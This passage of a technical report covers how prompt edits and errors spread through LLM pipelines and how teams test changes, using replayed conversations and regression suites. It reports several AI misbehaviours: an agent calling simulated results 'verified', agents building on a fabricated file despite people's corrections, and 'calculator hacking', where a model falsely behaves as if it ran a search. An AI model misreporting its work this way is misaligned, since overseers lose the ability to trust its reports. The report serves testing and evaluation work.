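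*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), a study of models that revise their own instructions, provides a more suitable baseline. To see how much any edit might change the score, the study tested ten versions of each prompt that differed only in whitespace, which changes how the text divides into tokens but not the words. On 240 questions, these versions changed accuracy by −0.4 to +1.7 points for Qwen3-4B and by −1.7 to +4.2 points for Phi-4-mini. Repeating identical prompts on another set of 180 questions changed whether the answer was correct for only two of them.

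If adding a sensible-looking line to Phi-4-mini's prompt raised its score by four points, the line's meaning might have had nothing to do with the gain. By the same standard, the study reports a 0.6-point difference in its own results as tentative. Commey measured a fall of 17 cases in 30, which is far outside the range for either small model, though it came from different models and tasks. The two small models' ranges won't carry over to a large one. A team can measure its own range by running its test suite on several whitespace variants of the current prompt, and then compare that range with the effect of the real edit.

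### Which edits are risky in current models

The evidence of harm is strongest for edits that change how long an answer is, what form it takes or how much the model reasons. In He's first experiment, Qwen3-4B revised a prompt that contained a line asking for reasoning under 150 words and an answer in a fixed format. Revisions that kept the line lowered the score by 4.9 points on average, while those that rewrote it lowered the score by 26.0. The model chose which lines to rewrite, so this was not a controlled comparison. More than half of the newly failed answers reached the length limit, used the wrong format or never stated an answer. Allowing longer answers and scoring them more leniently roughly halved the overall loss. In a second experiment, the model could not edit the length and format line, and revisions of a sound prompt lowered the score by at most one point.

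Stronger models show a related effect. Ku found that switching off the thinking phase lowered accuracy by up to 8 points in the two models that allowed it, while rewording the prompt made almost no difference. An edit that shortens a model's reasoning is therefore riskier than its wording suggests.

Adding a rule to a long list is also risky. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 simple rules, such as words to include and a required number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that followed all of them, in any format. Following every rule is a strict standard, since a model that independently followed each rule 95% of the time would satisfy all 80 in under 2% of answers. But developers whose prompts contain dozens of rules should still expect most answers to break some of them, and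 a new rule may change which ones.

The evidence on shared definitions and generic advice is weaker for current models. The chef category produced a small, borderline shift in a 2026 model, and the severe damage from generic rules occurred in a much older, smaller model. Such edits are worth testing on every task that uses the prompt, but these two experiments don't show how often such edits do harm.

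With strong models, rewording or reformatting a short prompt is the least risky kind of edit, as long as a person rather than a program reads the result. Long inputs are an exception. Eliav found that with 128,000 tokens of reference material, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points depending on whether the same facts appeared as a table, prose, plain lines or marked-up lists. No format was best for every model. Small models can be sensitive even to short prompts. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that moving the instruction away from a one-sentence text lowered these models' scores by 6 to 47 points on classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic, but had no consistent effect on longer reasoning questions.

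## How does a change in one component spread through a pipeline?

Many products answer a request in several steps, each with its own prompt. Suppose the invented shop rebuilds its assistant this way. One model rewrites the customer's message as a search query, a retrieval tool fetches help pages, a planner picks the next action, and a composer writes the reply. This is a pipeline, a system in which the output of one model call or tool becomes the input of another, and each step is a component. If a developer edits only the rewriter's prompt, the composer may still receive different help pages, or the planner may look up the customer's order instead of using the help pages.

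The composer receives only what the other components pass on, not the edited line itself. A team can record what passes between components and compare it across runs, so the spread of a change through a pipeline is easier to measure than interference within one prompt.

### Links that amplify and links that absorb

In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) of the software company ServiceNow measured the links in two business assistants already in use, System P and System Q, and in a public question-answering pipeline. System P resembles the shop's assistant, with an extra component that labels each message (such as small talk) and a planner that can repeat its loop up to five times.

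To measure a change, we need a distance between two outputs, and the right distance depends on the kind of output. For labels, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For sets of documents, it is the share of documents that appear in only one of the two sets. If two searches return 20 documents each and have 15 in common, they cover 25 different documents, 10 of which appear in only one set, so the distance is 10/25 = 0.4. For text, a small model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and passages with similar meanings get a small distance.

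The sensitivity ratio of the link from component *i* to component *j* is the average, over many pairs of runs, of

*d*ⱼ / *d*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ is the distance between the two outputs of component *i*, and *d*ⱼ is the distance between the two outputs of component *j*. The average includes only pairs in which the output of *i* changed noticeably. A link with a ratio above 1 amplifies changes, and a link with a ratio below 1 absorbs them.

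Nilayam and Nayak ran each of 500 requests through System P three times at temperature 0 and compared the runs of each request. Nobody edited anything between runs, so the ratios measure how ordinary run-to-run variation spreads.

| Link in System P | Average ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter to retrieval | 1.128 | 0.650 |
| Rewriter to planner | 0.297 | 0.141 |
| Message labels to planner | 0.857 | 0.327 |
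| Retrieval to planner | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Retrieval to composer | 0.313 | 0.088 |
| Planner to composer | 1.069 | 0.537 |

Multiplying the average ratios along a route estimates how much of a change reaches the end. From the rewriter through retrieval and the planner to the composer, the product is 1.128 × 0.295 × 1.069 ≈ 0.356, so a change to the rewriter's output should shrink, on average, to about a third of its size by the time it reaches the reply. If the rewriter's output changed by 0.30, the retrieved pages would change by about 0.34, the planner's output by 0.10 and the reply by 0.11. The researchers also compared the rewriter's output directly with the composer's and got a ratio of 0.366, only 3% higher than the product.

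The close match supports the multiplication less strongly than it seems to. The rewriter also feeds the planner directly, and retrieval also feeds the composer directly, so a change can reach the reply by three routes. Multiplying the ratios along each route gives 0.356, 0.353 and 0.317. If each route carried a separate share of the change, the total would be about 1.03, nearly three times the measured value. The ratios for single links probably overlap, since the one between the rewriter and the planner also includes changes that travelled through retrieval. The product gave a good estimate in System P, but a team with a branching pipeline should check it against a direct measurement.

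A component can also affect the reply more than its place in the diagram suggests. The component that labels messages has no direct link to the composer, yet the direct comparison gave a ratio of 0.879 between its output and the reply. Its output rarely varied between runs, but when it did, most of the change reached the reply.

In System Q, most links amplified changes. Two models, one fast and one slow, plan in parallel, and their plans lead to a company search, a reranker (which sorts the search results by relevance) and a generator that writes the answer. The links from the fast planner had ratios of 3.6 to the search, 9.0 to the reranker and 3.0 to the generator. The link from the reranker to the generator absorbed changes, with a ratio of 0.34.

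The average distance between repeated runs was 0.180 for the fast planner and 0.538 for the reranker, a factor of three. The average ratio of 9.0 therefore does not mean that the reranker's output usually changed nine times as much as the planner's. An average of ratios gives a lot of weight to pairs in which the planner's output barely changed, because dividing by a very small distance produces a very large ratio.

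The ratio can also include variation that the second component produces by itself. The public pipeline answers questions that need facts from more than one document. It writes a search query, retrieves passages, writes a second query, retrieves again and answers. The link from the first query to the second has a ratio of 3.23, so it counts as a strong amplifier. But even when the first query was the same in both runs, the second differed by 0.280 on average, compared with 0.312 over all pairs. Most of the variation in the second query therefore did not depend on changes in the first. The link from the first query to the first retrieval, with a ratio of 1.37, is a clearer case because the retrieved passages changed only when the query did.

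### When a small change sends a request down another path

The medians in System P are all well below the averages. On the two links that amplify changes on average, 52% to 65% of the pairs had a ratio below 1, meaning that the change shrank. Another 12% to 23% had a ratio above 1.5, and the largest ratios were about 7.

Thresholds can produce this pattern. If a search tool returns the best 20 pages, a change has no effect on which pages later components receive as long as the same pages stay in the top 20. But if one word in the query moves a page from 20th place to 21st, no later component receives that page. Nilayam and Nayak traced some of the largest ratios to single-word changes in the query that altered which documents the search returned.

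A routing decision works in a similar way but has larger consequences. The shop's planner might choose between "explain the refund policy" and "look up this customer's refund". For a message near the border between the two, a slightly different query and one different help page may change the choice. The assistant then runs different tools, and the customer gets a different kind of answer. This is path divergence, a difference in which steps a pipeline takes as well as in what those steps output.

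Even when nobody changed System P, 12.9% of the pairs of repeated runs showed path divergence, meaning the pipeline took different steps for the same request. In another 76.3%, it took the same steps with somewhat different contents.

The researchers then replaced the rewriter's prompt with alternative versions, and the new runs took a different path from the original ones in 37.5% of 515 comparisons. This is the study's most direct evidence that changing one component's prompt can alter what the rest of a pipeline does. However, the edit did not necessarily triple the rate, because the 12.9% comes from all 500 requests, whereas the 37.5% comes from 115 messages that the researchers chose for seeming close to a routing decision. Such messages may change paths unusually often even under the old prompt. The alternative prompts also changed the rewriter's output by about 0.70 to 0.75 on average,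 much more than many small edits would.

In the typical case near the threshold, the rewriter's output changed by 0.225 and the set of retrieved documents by 0.367. The planner's output changed by only about 0.01, but the change included a label that controls what happens next. A team monitoring the average distance at the planner would have seen almost no change just before the pipeline took a different path.

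Nilayam and Nayak estimate that path divergence begins when the rewriter's output changes by about 0.25. They call this an upper bound because they had few test cases with changes below 0.4. Changes below 0.25 might also alter the path.

They also altered other components' outputs directly. Changing the message-type label led to different paths in 36.5% of comparisons, almost the same share as changing the rewriter's prompt, but the effects spread differently. After the label change, the planner's output moved by about 0.27 and the composer's by about 0.53. Forcing the pipeline to treat a web search as necessary added a step and changed the path in 75.9% of comparisons. Instructing it to treat its existing context as sufficient removed the retrieval step, and the path changed in 63.4% of the cases where the instruction made a difference. These figures show how much a single routing field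 can affect the path, but not how often an ordinary prompt edit would change one.

The public pipeline makes no routing decisions and always takes the same five steps, so its path never diverged in 1,500 comparisons. The content of its outputs still varied, by 0.255 on average. The final answers varied least, by 0.116, perhaps because different passages can contain the same fact. An edit to this pipeline can make answers worse, but it can't cause the assistant to skip a search or run an extra tool.

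Path divergence can also be harmless, since the new path may lead to an equally good or better answer. Nilayam and Nayak measured how far outputs and paths changed, but their measurements don't show how many of the changed answers were worse. For a product team, a high rate of divergence is a reason to read the affected conversations.

ServiceNow's changes to the two systems illustrate how teams can use these measurements. In System P, the planner and composer sometimes gave sharply different answers to the same request, depending on one label. The team added a combined path for borderline requests and edited the planner's prompt to favour it, and the differences then became less common. In System Q, the reranker varied more than any other component, but most of that variation did not carry through to the generator's output. When the team removed the reranker, quality improved and answers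 arrived faster, though the researchers give no figures for either improvement.

In a third case, the problem was in the tests themselves. The team had increased the number of documents that System P retrieved from 10 to 20, but had not updated the reference answers for its tests. The references then covered at most half of the retrieved documents, and this mismatch affected the tests for retrieval, the planner and the composer. If the team had not traced the problem to the outdated references, it might have concluded that all three components had become worse.

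### What happens to a planted error

The ratios describe changes of any kind, including harmless rewordings. Other researchers have studied what happens when an early component passes on something false, usually by planting an error in its output and following it through the rest of the pipeline.

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, had a Claude model work through chains of arithmetic in which each stage used the result of the one before. They planted a fault at the first stage and varied the length of the chain from three to seven stages, across 750 runs. Three kinds of fault corrupted every later stage they could reach: false information in the context, conflicting results from earlier work, and acting before the needed information was available. In a seven-stage chain, that meant five corrupted stages. An ambiguous instruction corrupted 3.7 stages on average, because the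 model sometimes worked out what the instruction meant. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself, and no later stage was wrong at any chain length.

Damage grew steadily with pipeline length partly because of how the experiment was designed. If stage four must add 7 to the result of stage three, a wrong result at stage three will normally make stage four wrong too. The growth is therefore weak evidence about pipelines whose later steps can consult other information. The contrast between kinds of fault is more informative, and it held for three Claude models of different strengths. When the researchers presented the same calculations as a loan application, the three most damaging faults still ruined every run, but the model recovered from only 70% of the tool failures instead of all of them.

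Retrying did not help with the most damaging faults, because the retry used the same false information and produced the same error. A prompt edit that makes a component misread certain messages would probably have the same effect, since the edited line is still there when the component runs again.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors in a more realistic task. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst agent calculated changes and ratios from them, a writer agent turned the results into a report, and a reviewer agent checked the report for consistency. Each agent received only the text that the previous one wrote. After the researcher agent finished, Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15–40%.

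With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report. The rest were lost earlier, for example because a later agent omitted them. With a check at the end of the pipeline, 58.4% reached the report, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With checks at every handoff between agents, 16.2% reached it.

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their example may show why. A company's costs were $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent reports $71.2 billion. Anyone with the filing can spot the error. The analyst agent then calculates a percentage increase from the false figure, and the writer agent attributes the increase to supply problems. The reviewer agent doesn't have the filing and finds the report consistent. In a separate test, also without the filings, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher agent's output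 but only 50.9% in the finished report.

The check at the end also had no agent after it to correct any false figure it flagged, while the checks at the handoffs passed their corrections on to the next agent. The nearly unchanged survival rate of 58.4% is therefore partly a result of the experiment's design. A final check that sent the report back for repair might have done much better, but the experiment did not include one.

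The early checks also had drawbacks. In 87 of 266 interventions, the later agents dropped the false figure without replacing it with the right one. The reports scored 3.93 out of 5 for internal consistency, compared with 4.44 with only the final check. That score doesn't measure whether the figures are true, so it doesn't reflect the main benefit of the checks.

### One exposed component or many

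The damage also depends on how many components receive the error. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of arranging several agents, including chains, votes and debates, with three Qwen models. The agents answered questions that required facts from more than one document. A factual error in the input that all the agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Giving the error to only one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points.

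The likely explanation is that agents with a correct input can outvote or correct one that was misled, but no such agent remains when all of them have the same false information. For the shop, this suggests that a wrong sentence is more dangerous in a refund policy that several components read than in the instructions of one component. Something similar may happen within a single prompt, since in the trial on the job-scoring agent, an edit to a shared table appeared to have a larger effect than a separate block of text.

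Yu and colleagues also tested whether a team can predict the effect on the whole system from measurements of its parts. They measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined these responses along the links to predict how much the final output would change. The predictions put the test conditions in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 (1 would be a perfect ordering), compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that ignored the steps in between. They were only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the change, with average errors of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26. Measurements of single components may therefore help a team decide which edits to worry about most, but they are a poor guide to how much damage a particular edit will do.

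The component that changes most is not always the one at fault. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to identify it by picking the agent with the largest change, they were right in 43% of cases. Subtracting the change each agent had inherited from earlier ones raised the success rate to 77%.

Nilayam and Nayak cite a much larger effect, the 17.2-fold error amplification that Kim and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. That figure compares errors in a group of agents with errors in a single agent. The agents in the group worked separately and didn't check one another's work before the system combined it. With a coordinating agent, the ratio was 4.4. Both numbers compare designs for a whole system. They don't measure how much an error grows from one step to the next, and a developer can't use them to predict how far the effect of an edit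 will spread.

### Errors that arise on their own

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems to find where errors start when they are not deliberately planted. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run, and a typical error took another two-thirds of the run to become visible. The most common causes were bad decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

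In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In one case, an agent responsible for verification noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. In 29 runs, an agent or tool did flag a problem, but no response fully removed the false belief. The agents usually made a new plan based on the same belief, and the problem returned in another form.

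These figures don't show how often agents correct their errors, because the sample contains only runs that failed. Agents may have used similar evidence to correct errors in many successful runs. A Claude model did the labelling, and no people labelled the same runs with the same scheme. In the 88 runs that already had human labels for the decisive mistake, the step where the model placed the start of the error was within one step of that mistake 59% of the time. Some disagreement is natural, since a decisive mistake can come later than the first error.

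A text search, which did not depend on the model's labels, showed that a content filter at the model provider had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had originally blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25, usually the one that browsed the web. A developer who trusted their labels might have edited the browsing agent's prompt when the fault was in the harness.

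### Conditions under which errors die out

A later component can repair an error if it can redo the work. In the arithmetic chains, the model still had the numbers when the tool failed, so it could calculate the result without the tool. If the shop's order lookup fails, the composer cannot work out the delivery date from the help pages.

Independent information can also stop an error. Chen and colleagues told a model to look for faults and correct them, and gave it the trusted value from the stage before the error. It recovered in 67% of the hard cases. Given the same instructions without the trusted value, it recovered in 8%, about the same as with no special instructions. An instruction such as "check the previous result carefully" may therefore achieve little if the component has nothing to check the result against.

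The strongest evidence that errors don't always grow comes from chains in which every agent could read the original question. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), two or three models answered each question in turn, with each model reading the question and all earlier answers. The questions covered ten topics. In the chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the third. Later models corrected or weakened 54.6% of the unsupported claims that the researchers followed from one answer to the next, and made 7.3% worse.

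Part of the fall may come from the choice of models. The averages for each model match those for each position, so the first answer apparently always came from GPT-5.3 and the third from Llama 3 70B. In other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338, higher than the original order's 0.272 but still below the 0.417 of a single model. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from the chain itself. However, factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769. Later models deleted some claims instead of correcting them, and occasionally removed or distorted true ones.

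This result does not contradict the surviving figures in Singh and Pawar's reports. Their agents saw only the previous agent's text, and a plausible dollar amount is hard to doubt without the filing. A model that has read the question "How does photosynthesis work?" can compare an earlier answer with what it learned in training. Access to the question is a plausible reason for the different outcomes, but it is unproven because the experiments differ in many other ways.

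A second model is not automatically an independent source. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The report also describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share chats and files. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. A Claude model created an empty file with a matching name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. The agents came from different companies, but they all relied on the same shared files.

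Structured handoffs keep some misunderstandings from spreading. One component passes the next a form with fixed fields instead of a paragraph. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an employee asks for a flight to Sydney and does not mention the departure city. If the booking agent receives a written summary, it assumes that the employee is leaving from head office and buys the wrong ticket. It stops and asks if it instead receives a form with an empty field for the departure airport. Software can also check every form.

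A form does not check whether a completed field is true, so it would accept costs of $71.2 billion as readily as $63.1 billion. Singh and Pawar suggest that structured handoffs might stop figures from losing their sources, but they did not test this. A prompt edit that breaks the expected format can also make the next component reject the whole output, but this failure is visible and usually easier to fix than a false figure in a fluent report.

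Checks work best where the evidence is still available. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, the check straight after the researcher agent caught 75.4% of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9%. The first check compared plain figures with reference values. The shop could similarly compare a refund amount with the order record before the composer writes it into a friendly explanation. This method would be harder to apply to a judgement, such as whether a customer sounds upset enough to need a human.

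### A planted error is not a prompt edit

The experiments on planted errors can help to estimate what happens after a prompt edit has made a component produce something false. They cannot be used to estimate how often edits cause harm, because a planted error always makes the component's output wrong, while a prompt edit usually leaves most outputs correct and may improve many of them.

The two parts of the estimate multiply. Suppose an edit to a researcher agent's prompt raises the share of false figures in its output from 2% to 3%. If 60.7% of those false figures survive, as in Singh and Pawar's pipeline without checks, the share that reaches the report rises from about 1.2% to 1.8%. The edit adds only 0.6 percentage points despite the high survival rate, because it rarely causes an error. The 2% and 3% are invented, and the real survival rate would depend on the pipeline and the kind of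 error. An edit is likely to produce subtler mistakes than a figure that is off by 15–40%, which may make them harder to catch.

The rewriter experiment in System P is closer to an edit because the researchers changed a prompt. It shows that such a change can affect routing decisions several steps later. The evidence is limited because the changes were large, the researchers selected borderline messages, and they did not measure harm.

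Experiments with planted errors also leave out one way an edit can do damage. They change what a component receives but not its prompt, while a developer may edit the prompt of the component that catches other components' mistakes. Suppose a model checks the figures at each handoff and lets through 16.2% of false ones, the rate that Singh and Pawar measured for their automatic checks. With 2% of figures false at the start, about 0.3% reach the report. If a new line such as "be brief and don't repeat earlier work" made the model stop checking, the share would return to about 1.2%. That edit would do more harm than the one to the researcher agent, even though it would cause no new errors. Testing the checking model on correct inputs would not reveal the problem.

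## What can be caught before release with test suites and past conversations?

A team can catch a fault before it reaches customers only if its stored inputs include a situation where the fault occurs and its checks can detect it. For example, the invented shop's 60-word limit would pass a suite that asks about return postage if the suite checked only the answer's length.

### What goes into a regression suite

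A regression suite is a fixed set of inputs, each with one or more checks, that a team runs on every new version. Commey recommends 50 to 200 cases, few enough to rerun after every edit, and at least 100 for an early-stage product. The cases should cover each main use of the product and include inputs written to trigger known failures.

"Be accurate" is too vague to check, so the team has to break it into specific requirements. For a refund question, the shop could require that the amount match the order record, that the answer state who pays the postage, and that the assistant hand over to a human if the record is missing. A simple rule can check the amount, but judging whether the explanation is clear takes a grader or a person. Commey roughly estimates that checking 1,000 answers costs one cent with exact matching, $10 to $50 with a grader and more than $1,000 with people. It therefore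 makes sense to use rules wherever they are enough, graders for most of the rest, and people to check a sample and measure how often the graders are wrong.

Some checks don't need a known correct answer. For example, the team can ask the same question in two wordings and look for contradictions. If the assistant promises a refund in one response and refuses it in the other, at least one answer is wrong.

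A suite needs several kinds of check because a new version can get worse in one respect but not in others. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared Python code from older and newer models by testing its results, scanning it for common defects and timing it. Readability changed little, but execution time worsened by up to 80% when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o, a slowdown that checking only for correct results would have missed.

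Results vary by chance, so Jarmak treats three runs per version as a workable minimum. More runs reduce the chance variation on the chosen cases, and adding cases makes it less likely that the sample is unrepresentative. Jarmak also advises deciding beforehand how large a difference would change the decision, then working out whether the suite could detect a difference that size. If it couldn't, "no significant difference" is poor evidence that the edit is safe.

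### Comparing both versions on the same requests

Small losses take more requests to detect. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 stored requests through both versions and gets these results.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 755 | 60 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 155 |

The old version passes 81.5% and the new one 78.5%, a net loss of 3 points. The versions had the same result on 910 requests, so those don't favour either one. If the versions were equally good, the other 90 would tend to split evenly, like 90 coin tosses, and the standard error of the difference between the two counts would be √90 ≈ 9.5. The actual difference is 30, or about 3.2 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 500 comparisons. This calculation is McNemar's test.

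If the shop had instead tested each version on a separate sample of 1,000 requests, with about 80% passing, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 percentage points. The same 3-point loss would then be about 1.7 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large in nearly one comparison in ten, partly because one sample might contain more hard requests than the other.

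The general formula for the variance of the average difference shows where the gain comes from:

(*s*²ₒₗ𝒹 + *s*²ₙₑᵥᵥ − 2 Cov) / *n*

The first two terms are the variances of the two versions' results, and the covariance measures how much the versions tend to succeed and fail on the same requests. In the shop's case, the two variances add up to about 0.32, and subtracting twice the covariance leaves about 0.09. With separate samples there is no covariance to subtract, so the shop would need about 3.6 times as many requests per version for the same precision.

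Pairing works only if both versions face the same situation. Jarmak found that one planned experiment broke this rule, because one version would have received a modified copy of the code and the other the original. The shop would make a similar mistake if the old version looked up an order before delivery and the new version did so afterwards. If the versions run one after the other, a temporary fault at the model provider could also spoil many of the new version's answers, so alternating between them is safer.

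The team should also read the 60 conversations that got worse, because a net figure can hide what went wrong in them. If most of them concern return postage, one more line in the prompt may fix the problem. Jarmak cites nearly 6,000 runs in which Tank and Nama (2026) gave office agents written procedures for their tasks. The best procedures outperformed the others mainly because they caused fewer regressions, which the net change in success did not show.

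### Removing one line at a time

A team can use ablation to find which line of a prompt caused a drop in performance, as Anthropic did with the word limits in Claude Code. The team removes one line, reruns the same requests and compares the results with those of the full prompt. The rerun should cover every task that uses the prompt, because a line can help one task and hurt another, as Commey's generic rules did.

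Testing each line of a 40-line prompt on 200 cases, three times each, takes 24,000 answers. Even if none of the lines had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would flag about two of them. Any line that looks harmful therefore needs a second test on fresh cases.

An ablation measures what a line contributes to one particular prompt. If a prompt has two instructions to be brief, removing either may change nothing because the other still applies. If two lines cause a problem only in combination, removing either one fixes it, so the test cannot identify a single line as the cause. Deleting a line also shortens the prompt, which may itself have a small effect.

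A useful prompt instruction can look useless if none of the test cases need it. In one of Jarmak's benchmarks, an agent worked on a task for 41 turns without using the tool under test, so that task didn't help measure the tool. Similarly, a test suite with no cases about lost parcels can't show the benefit of an instruction about them, and a team that trusted the result might delete the instruction.

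### Choosing tests when a full rerun costs too much

A short answer about a delivery takes little compute to regenerate, but a coding agent can need dozens of steps to repair a software fault. Muse and colleagues tried CASPER, their method for choosing which tests to rerun, on 500 repair tasks. They used two model changes and two revisions that the developers of an open-source agent had made to its prompt.

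The first revision reworded the instructions for submitting finished work and renamed the submission command. The share of faults repaired fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. The second let the agent issue commands as tool calls instead of in a rigid text format, and the share rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. Despite this overall gain, the agent did worse on 12 of 60 groups of similar tasks after the second revision, compared with 28 of 52 after the first.

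Those counts probably overstate the damage. A group counts as worse if it has just one additional failure, and some groups have only five tasks. CASPER also builds each group so that nearly all its tasks passed, or nearly all failed, under the old version. A group in which every task passed can only stay the same or get worse, so ordinary variation between runs would make some groups look worse even without an edit.

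CASPER extracts ten signals from the old version's logs, such as the share of steps the agent spent testing its work, and groups tasks that have similar signals and the same outcome. After an edit, it runs one to four tasks from each group and ranks the groups, starting with those where it predicts the agent has become worse. The team can work down the list until its budget runs out.

Checking groups in the ranked order revealed those that had regressed earlier than checking them in random order. Measured by the area under a curve of regressions found against groups checked, the improvement was 8% to 49%, depending on the change and the number of tasks sampled. But random order is an easy standard to beat, and running four tasks from each of 52 groups already uses 208 of the 500 tasks. CASPER's predictions also rely on results from earlier changes, which a new product doesn't have. A team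 without them could run a small core of tests after every edit and the full suite before each release.

### Forecasting faults from real conversations

Past conversations record what customers actually asked, so they can include situations that nobody thought to put in a handwritten test suite. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used past conversations at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

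Researchers drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software had removed identifying details. For each message, they kept the conversation up to and including that message and had the candidate model write a new reply in place of the original. A grader labelled the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and false claims about using a tool. The share of new replies with a given label was the forecast for how often that misbehaviour would occur after release. Once the model was released, the same grader labelled its real replies so the researchers could check the forecast's accuracy.

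The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers changed the model each time, but a team could use the same procedure to test a prompt edit by keeping the model the same and changing its instructions.

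Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a set of hard prompts that OpenAI already used before releases. OpenAI explains in the safety report for GPT-5.6 that it built this set around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 29.4% of the hard prompts about harassment, but the grader found harassment in only about 70 of every 100,000 real replies.

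In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so they couldn't show a change. Thirteen cases are too few to measure either method's success rate precisely.

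Forecasting the rate is harder than forecasting whether it will rise or fall. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

The simulation did not beat a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. It was better in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. The result for the larger changes makes the simulation look better than it is, because a forecast of no change will do badly on cases selected for having changed. A team also can't know before release which rates will change that much.

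In its announcement, OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded them before seeing the results. According to the paper, the researchers improved the simulation and replaced the forecasts after the model's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The original forecasts of the rates were not significantly more accurate than estimates from the hard prompts (*p* = 0.13). The revised forecasts were significantly more accurate, but *p* rose from 0.006 to 0.047 when the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt estimates.

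### The largest miss and its cause

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer forecast.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, since neither the model nor the users' questions had changed. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service,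 and they have since corrected this. The shop could make the same kind of error if its replay used different settings or left out a tool.

The simulation did better at revealing that calculator hacking existed. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of that model's simulated replies would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the search.

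Rates of misbehaviour also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. Some of the weekly variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to system prompts and other adjustments during these periods. A team that compares this month's fault rate with last month's can wrongly attribute a change to an edit when it came from a shift in what customers ask. Running the old and new versions on the same conversations avoids this mistake. The weekly variation also suggests that forecasts should use the most recent conversations available.

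### Replaying conversations that use tools

A replay, like shadow mode, must not carry out real refunds. It also can't simply reuse the recorded result of a tool call, because the new version may call the tool with a different order or amount. Coding agents are even harder to replay because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files.

Williams and colleagues had another model write the results the tools would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results. It could also read from live services without changing them.

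A separate model then received a real ending and a simulated ending for each session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of cases without the extra material and in 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. Simulations of GPT-5.4 itself also showed rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use. The researchers sampled only sessions for which they had the complete state of the code, so other sessions may be harder to simulate.

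OpenAI has since used the method on newer models. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why models recognise ordinary tests

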